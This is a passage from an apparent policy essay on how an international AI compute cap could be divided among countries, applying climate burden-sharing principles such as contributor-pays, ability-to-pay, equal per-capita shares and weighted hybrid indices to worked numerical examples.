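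Contributor-pays would leave the leader with at least 50 units, even if the leader had caused all of the risk and bore the whole cut. It would still have half of the world's compute with a twentieth of the world's people.

Reducing shares according to benefit takes less from the leader, because some of the gains went to people elsewhere. The poor state's users gained only a little, but the resulting deduction is enough to take all three of its units.

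Charging by income gives the strangest result. The leader uses over two thirds of the compute but has only 35% of the income, so it gets 89 units, more than under any other rule. The rich non-developer has to give up all 12 of its units and is still 7.8 short, which leaves it with a negative allocation that it must cover with money. The leader and the challenger would together have permits for 109 units, nine over the cap, and the other two parties would have to pay them to give up those nine.

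The principle that the rich should pay more works much better for dividing financial costs than for dividing cuts in compute. A country with a third of the world's income can reasonably pay a third of the cost of inspections, but it can't give up a third of the compute if it never had that much. Hardly anyone who holds this principle would want a poor state to pay the leading state for reducing its compute.

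### Starting from equal shares per person

All four rules above begin with what each party uses now. Suppose the negotiators instead start by dividing the 100 units equally per person, which gives the leader 5, the challenger 20, the rich non-developer 15 and the poor state 60. The negotiators then take back 20 units in proportion to contribution and return them equally per person.

The leader loses 14 units (70% of the 20) and gets back 1 (5% of the 20), so it ends up with 5 − 14 + 1 = −8 units. The next table shows the same calculation for the other principles.

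| Adjustment to equal shares | Leader | Challenger | Rich non-developer | Populous poor state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| 20 units by contribution | −8 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 71.8 |
| 20 units by benefit | −6 | 20 | 15 | 71 |
| 20 units by income | −1 | 19 | 11.4 | 70.6 |

Moving from grandfathering to equal shares takes nearly 64 units from the leader, and holding it responsible for the risk takes another 13. More than four fifths of its loss therefore comes from the choice of baseline, which doesn't depend on who created the risk.

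The size of the adjustment is also arbitrary. If the negotiators took back and returned 60 units instead of 20, the leader would get −34 units by contribution and −13 by income. The gap between the two principles would be 21 units, the same as in the earlier table, where the leader got 68 or 89. Changing the baseline changes the leader's allocation by 102 units under either principle.

The challenger gets between 19 and 23 units in every row of both tables, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total, so it has little reason to care which rule the others choose. The choice matters a great deal to the rich non-developer, which gets the most under equal shares with a deduction for contribution and the least under present use with a cut by income.

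Each baseline favours some parties over others. *Multiscale Orientation Values* warns that grandfathering can give larger budgets to those who overused a resource in the past. Equal shares would give the poor state 20 times the compute it uses now, so it would have to sell most of its permits or find the money for data centres. If it sold them all back to the leader, the pattern of compute use would hardly change, but the leader would pay the poor state a great deal of money.

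Negotiators could also change the baseline gradually. Climate negotiators have long discussed plans that start from each country's present emissions and move towards equal emissions per person by an agreed date. Halfway through a similar transition for compute, the leader in the example would have about 37 units and the poor state 31, before any deduction.

Bornstein and Bedi choose a baseline for companies that is close to present use. They reject equal allowances because a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, would have to turn many of them away, while a small company such as Harvey AI would get more than it needs. Their formula, which they take from carbon markets, is

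allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of operations a company performs for its users, and the benchmark is the energy an operation should take. Suppose two companies each perform 100 operations, one using 80 units of energy and the other 120, and the benchmark is 0.9 units per operation. Each gets an allowance of 90 units. The efficient company can sell 10, and the wasteful one has to buy 30.

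The assistance factor is normally one, but regulators can lower it to penalise a company, for example for breaking the previous year's limit. A treaty could use the same factor to reduce the shares of parties that contributed to frontier AI risk. At 0.9, a leader due 68.75 units would get about 62. This would be easy to administer, but someone would have to justify choosing 0.9 over 0.8, and the leader's share would still be based on its present size.

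### Rough figures for the United States and China

The table applies the same arithmetic to real countries to give a rough idea of the stakes. It shows the percentage of the capped total each would get if a treaty cut the world's compute by 37.5%, as in the example. If each country's 2022–2026 supply is taken as its present holdings, the United States would start with 72%, China with 10% and everyone else with 18%. The table also assumes that the "over half" of large models made in the United States means 55%, and that the United States has 25% of the world's income and China 17%.

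| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Cut shared by number of large models | 82 | 1 | 17 |
| Cut shared by number of frontier models since 2023 | 55 | 16 | 29 |
| Cut shared by income | 100 | 6 | −6 |
| Equal shares per person | 4 | 17 | 79 |

Contributor-pays gives China either 1% or 16% of the world's compute, depending on how contribution is measured. A Chinese negotiator would not accept a count of all large models, while an American one would prefer it to grandfathering. The choice of measure is therefore too important to leave to a technical committee.

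Using income again favours the United States, whose share of the world's compute is far larger than its share of the world's income. The frontier count, which assigns all responsibility to the United States, leaves it with 55% of the cap. Only changing the baseline brings its share of the cap close to its share of the world's population.

These numbers depend on the size of the cut, and how the cut is divided matters more when it is larger. With a cut of 10%, the American share would be 69% under the frontier count, close to its share before the cut.

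### Hybrid formulas

Many writers on climate change think no single principle gives acceptable results, so they combine several. Page and Caney do this because contributor-pays leaves some costs uncovered and ability-to-pay alone assigns costs without regard to who caused the problem.

The simplest hybrid averages the percentages. If contribution and income each get half the weight in the four-party example, the leader bears 52.5% of the cut, the challenger 23.5%, the rich non-developer 20% and the poor state 4%. That leaves them with 78.5, 20.9, 0 and 0.6 units, respectively. The rich non-developer loses all its compute but no longer has to pay anyone.

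This average is modelled on the Responsibility-Capacity Index in the Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which Paul Baer and two colleagues designed for climate costs. In the 2007 version, which Page describes, a country's capacity is its total income, excluding the income of everyone below $9,000 a year, and its responsibility is its emissions from 1990 to 2005. The index assigned 34.3% of the world's climate costs to the United States, 26.6% to the European Union, 7% to China and 0.3% to India. If those costs came to 1% of world income, the United States would have paid about $212 billion a year and India about $2.1 billion.

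The 2007 index gave capacity 60% of the weight and responsibility 40%. Averaging with those weights would leave the leader in the example with 80.6 units and the rich non-developer with −1.6. Every ten percentage points of weight moved from income to contribution would lower the leader's allocation by 2.1 units and raise the rich non-developer's by about 1.6, so each party can work out which weight it prefers before the talks begin.

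Page mainly objects that the designers don't explain the 60/40 split. He also thinks that starting in 1990 places too little of the burden on Russia, and that the index leaves out how much countries gained from earlier emissions. He still considers the index the best of the three hybrids he compares, because it gives definite figures and accounts for individuals' incomes.

The shares also depend on whether a formula adds the two scores or multiplies them, as Page says the 2007 index did. Under multiplication, a party with no responsibility takes none of the cut, however rich it is. If the rich non-developer had contributed nothing to AI risk, adding the scores with 60/40 weights would still assign it about a fifth of the cut, because it has a third of the income. Norway, which is rich but has no frontier developer, would have good reason to ask for multiplication.

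Oxfam's 2007 index for sharing the cost of adapting to climate change gave responsibility and ability equal weight. The United States had 51.4% of the responsibility and 36% of the ability, so it would have paid about 44%. Page points out that Oxfam gave no argument for equal weights. Oxfam also exempted every country that scored below 0.9 on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Portugal scored 0.904 in 2004 and 0.897 in 2005, so whether it would have paid anything depended on which year Oxfam used. A compute treaty that exempted countries below a fixed income would have the same problem, which negotiators could reduce by averaging income over several years or phasing in the charge.

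Page's own proposal applies the principles in turn. Ability to pay determines who has to contribute, benefit sets a first division among them, and past contribution then adjusts it. In the example, the poor state would be exempt and keep its three units. Page doesn't say how large the adjustment for past contribution should be. If benefit and past contribution had equal weight, the leader would get 69.8 units, the challenger 22 and the rich non-developer 5.1. These shares are again close to those under grandfathering, since the calculation starts from present use.

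Governments have also proposed hybrids. During the 2024 negotiations over who should fund climate action in poor countries, Switzerland suggested charging the ten largest current emitters if their income per person was above a threshold. Canada also focused on the ten largest emitters, but it counted past emissions and wanted every country with an income above $52,000 per person to pay, regardless of its emissions. *Towards a political compromise on the contributor base question within the NCQG* (Grimm, Eckstein and colleagues, 2024) describes both proposals.

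For AI, it would matter a great deal whether a rule applied only to countries that are both large contributors and rich, or to countries that are either. A rule like Switzerland's requires both, so Norway would be exempt. A rule like Canada's requires only one, so it would apply to Norway because of its income. China would be near the top of any list of contributors, but a high enough income threshold would exempt it from a Swiss-style rule.

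Grimm and colleagues doubted that any formula could measure what countries can afford or are responsible for. Two countries with the same income may have very different debts and interest rates. Grimm and colleagues expected negotiators to settle for general wording instead of a method. General wording is harder to use for a compute cap, because inspectors need to know exactly how many chips each country may run.

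Another flaw of a weighted average is that it charges the rich non-developer from the first dollar, even when the leader and the challenger could cover the whole cost. Caney suggests charging contributors first and the rich only for what is left, which avoids this problem and the need to agree on a weight. The parties would still need to agree on a baseline.
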